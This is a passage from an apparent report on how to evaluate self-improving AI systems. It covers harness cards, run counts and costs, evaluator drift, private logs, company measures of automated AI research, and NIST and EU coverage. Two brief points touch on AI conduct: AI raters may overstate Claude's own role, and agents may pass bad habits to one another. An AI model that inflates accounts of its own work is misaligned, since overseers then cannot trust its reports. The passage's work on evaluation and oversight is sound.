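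Zhang and colleagues' ratio of 7.8 depends heavily on what they chose to compare, and they do not claim that it holds elsewhere. They picked models with nearly equal scores on a public ranking and made the minimal harness deliberately bare. Without that harness, the ratio falls to between 3 and 5, depending on the variance formula. The reversals are also less impressive than they sound, because some rest on gaps of half a point, while the standard error of each score could be as large as 3.5 points. The gain of 8.5 to 13 points from the minimal harness to the full one is better supported because all three models showed it.

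They consider two designs valid. In the first, every model runs in the same harness. This gives a clean ranking, but only for that harness, and any standard harness will suit some models better than others. It also hides improvements that developers make to their own harnesses. In the second, testers cross at least two models with at least two harnesses and report how much of the difference comes from each. Both designs need a "harness card", which describes seven aspects of the harness:

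- where the agent runs, and its limits on steps and time
- its tools
- how the harness selects and compresses the context
- its rules for retrying and stopping
- what it logs
- how it checks the agent's work
- which actions need permission.

Self-improving systems such as GEPA and Meta-Harness complicate the first design, because the harness is the part that learns. Testers can hold only the starting harness and the learning method constant, and they would need a new card for every snapshot. Comparing the cards for two snapshots would also show what the system changed.

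### Too few runs, and what more would cost

Many of the published values come from a handful of runs. In May 2026, Liu's eight runs with GPT-4o as evaluator gave text-to-visual coefficients from 0.738 to 1.741, with a standard deviation of 0.38. *EPC* recommends at least 30 runs for publication and aims for a 95% interval no wider than 0.1. The width of such an interval for N runs is about

2 × 1.96 × 0.38 / √N.

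Thirty runs would therefore give a width of 0.27, nearly three times the target. Reaching 0.1 would take about 220 runs.

With so few runs, a tester can't tell whether a change in the settings affected the result. On 27 June, five runs with GPT-4o averaged 1.254. Another five on the same day, through the same service but with answers limited to 500 tokens, averaged 0.795. If the runs varied as much as they did in May, the difference of 0.46 has a standard error of 0.24. The limit may have reduced coupling by a third, or the difference may be due to chance.

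Better statistics can extract more from the same data. In its report AI 800-3, the US standards agency NIST recommends generalised linear mixed models, which are regressions that separate sources of variation such as question difficulty and model ability. In a demonstration with 22 AI models and three question sets, these regressions often measured uncertainty more precisely than current methods. NIST also uses them to estimate "generalised accuracy", meaning accuracy on the wider range of questions from which a benchmark is drawn. For a self-improving system, testers could add terms for the snapshot and the learning run, but they would still need several learning runs to estimate the learning-run term.

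More runs also mean more calls to models. Each round of Liu's loop takes three calls: two to write the answers and one to judge them. Two task types need four phases, so 30 repetitions take

4 phases × 30 rounds × 3 calls × 30 repetitions = 10,800 calls.

One repetition alone takes 360 calls, although Liu's audit recommends the method as lightweight at about 100. With n task types, n phases start from equal weights and n(n − 1) start from another type's weights, for a total of n². Ten task types therefore need 100 phases and 270,000 calls.

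This measurement is cheap for simple requests but would use far more tokens for programming agents. Liu estimates that 10,800 calls to DeepSeek-chat cost about $15 and took 12 hours. At the same rate, ten task types would cost $375 and take 300 hours if the calls ran one after another. Liu's tasks are requests such as "Explain why the sky is blue", and the 10,800 calls used only about 16 million tokens. Gao and colleagues cite a programming agent that used 440,000 tokens per task. If each of the 7,200 answers used that many, measuring two task types would take 3.2 billion tokens, and measuring ten would take 79 billion.

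Testers can avoid most of this work by measuring only the pairs they have reason to worry about. For ten task types and five suspected effects, they need at most 15 phases, or 40,500 calls, but they won't find effects nobody suspected.

### Models that change and logs that stay private

*EPC* describes its reference values as tied to model versions that have since been deprecated. A new laboratory that gets a different γ can't tell whether it made a mistake or the evaluator changed, because it can't run the old version. Dating the values alerts readers to this problem but doesn't solve it. Liu recommends re-measuring the values monthly, which at 10,800 calls each time would take about 130,000 calls a year for each evaluator. This would show when the values changed but not why.

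An open-weight evaluator is a better check, because anyone can keep a copy and run the same model years later. A new laboratory would first reproduce the published value for this evaluator to confirm its procedure, and then measure the commercial one. Liu's audit lists such a test with Llama-3.1-70B among its planned experiments, at an estimated cost of about $50. The test would be more useful than another set of values for commercial models, even though few products use Llama-3.1-70B as an evaluator.

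Privacy is a harder obstacle. The EPC manifest must contain every task word for word. A shop whose agent learns from real customer conversations can't publish them, even though they are what changed the agent. Nguyen and colleagues note that there is no agreed way to audit such a change afterwards, and that an audit requires a record of the change and its effect. They find changes to prompts, code and small added modules easier to audit than changes to the main model's weights.

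The shop could publish the result for each test item under a code number, without the text. Outsiders could then calculate forgetting and shared errors, but they would have to trust the shop's scoring. It could also test its snapshots on invented conversations, which it can publish in full, though these may miss whatever was unusual about the real ones. The most thorough option is to let outside investigators read the logs in confidence. Wijk and colleagues could count the messages between OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face incident because they had access to the records, but an ordinary product is unlikely to get that much attention.

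### How developers measure automated research

AI companies also measure how far their models have taken over the work of building the next ones. This is self-improvement at the scale of a whole company, and the published measures have little in common.

| Developer | What it measures | Published result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Share of AI research and development that Claude "leads" | 26% in August 2026, from under 1% in February |
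| Anthropic | Share of merged code that Claude wrote | Over 80% in May 2026 |
| OpenAI | Whether a system can do research tasks that take a skilled person a few days | Reached in September 2026 |

The first figure comes from a September 2026 post by Anthropic on the pace of AI development, and the second from the company's *When AI builds itself* (2026). OpenAI calls its milestone an "automated research intern" and defines it in *Research acceleration* (2026) as a system that does well-defined tasks under human direction. Google also reports a share of code. Anthropic's further test is whether AI has produced a sustained twofold acceleration.

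None of these measures can be converted into another. If Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the same research would finish at most 1.35 times as fast (1 / 0.74). A twofold acceleration would require cutting the total time in half. But Claude may also lead experiments that nobody would otherwise have run, which would raise its share without making the original work any faster. A share of code measures speed even less directly, because researchers also have to interpret results and decide what to build.

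Anthropic discloses that it used its own models to rate who led each piece of work. These models may overstate Claude's role, and if the company changed the rating model between February and August, some of the rise could be evaluator drift. The usual remedies would be to re-rate the February work with the August model and have people rate a sample blind.

Outside studies suggest that activity can grow much faster than results. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents questions from unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to establish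 a success rate, but they show that agents can complete the engineering without reaching conclusions that experts accept.

The disclosures that Gao and colleagues request, particularly how often humans intervene, would make the companies' figures easier to interpret. More than half of the successful OpenAI agent tasks lasting four to eight hours needed a person to step in, according to *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, 2026). A success rate that includes such tasks measures the agent and its supervisor together.

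### What the official bodies cover

Official work on testing has concentrated on models that stay the same during the test. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until 31 March 2026 on a draft called AI 800-2. The draft covers automated benchmarks for language models and focuses on capabilities, though it notes that many of its practices also apply to properties such as robustness. In a response, researchers at Princeton called accuracy "necessary but insufficient" and asked NIST to make reliability a main objective of evaluation. Evaluations would then cover consistency between attempts, but not how a system changes from one snapshot to the next.

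A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), the international network of government AI institutes, covers less. It places tests of agents outside its scope, although it says that many of its practices apply to them. It refers readers to AI 800-2, an example protocol from METR and the work of Rabanser and colleagues. It lists reliability, harness design and the set-up of the isolated test environment as additional difficulties, but not learning after deployment.

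NIST's centre for AI standards announced a separate programme for agents, the AI Agent Standards Initiative, on 17 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation announced AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). The law firm Pillsbury's list of its subjects includes reliable interaction among agents from different vendors and methods for testing agents' performance, resilience, security and compliance. The initiative therefore covers interaction, but mostly in the sense of making systems work together. SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026) describes the aims as interoperability, identity and security. Agents that have verified identities and exchange messages in a standard format can still pass bad habits to one another.

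NIST is also starting to test models on data they have not seen, so that they cannot memorise the answers in advance. The programme, called AITE, will begin with models that handle both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. For a self-improving system, NIST would also have to decide whether the system may keep what it learns during the test. Keeping it would mean the data is no longer unseen when the test is repeated, but discarding it would mean the test measures the system at only one point in its development.

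The European Union comes closer to the problem in law, with the AI Act's paragraph on feedback loops, than in measurement.

Robot safety has the same gap, with more serious consequences. Nguyen and colleagues point out that existing standards assume a machine's behaviour is fixed and certified before delivery, and offer no clear way to recertify it after it has learned. They propose approving each update instead of the machine. An update would have to pass a check in simulation and leave a protected set of safety-critical skills no worse than before. They know of no humanoid robot that enforces the second condition. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), an October survey based on 683 papers, similarly bases its evidence requirements on the change from one agent state to the next. Each approval would expire with the next update, so the test would have to be practical to repeat every time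 the system learns.
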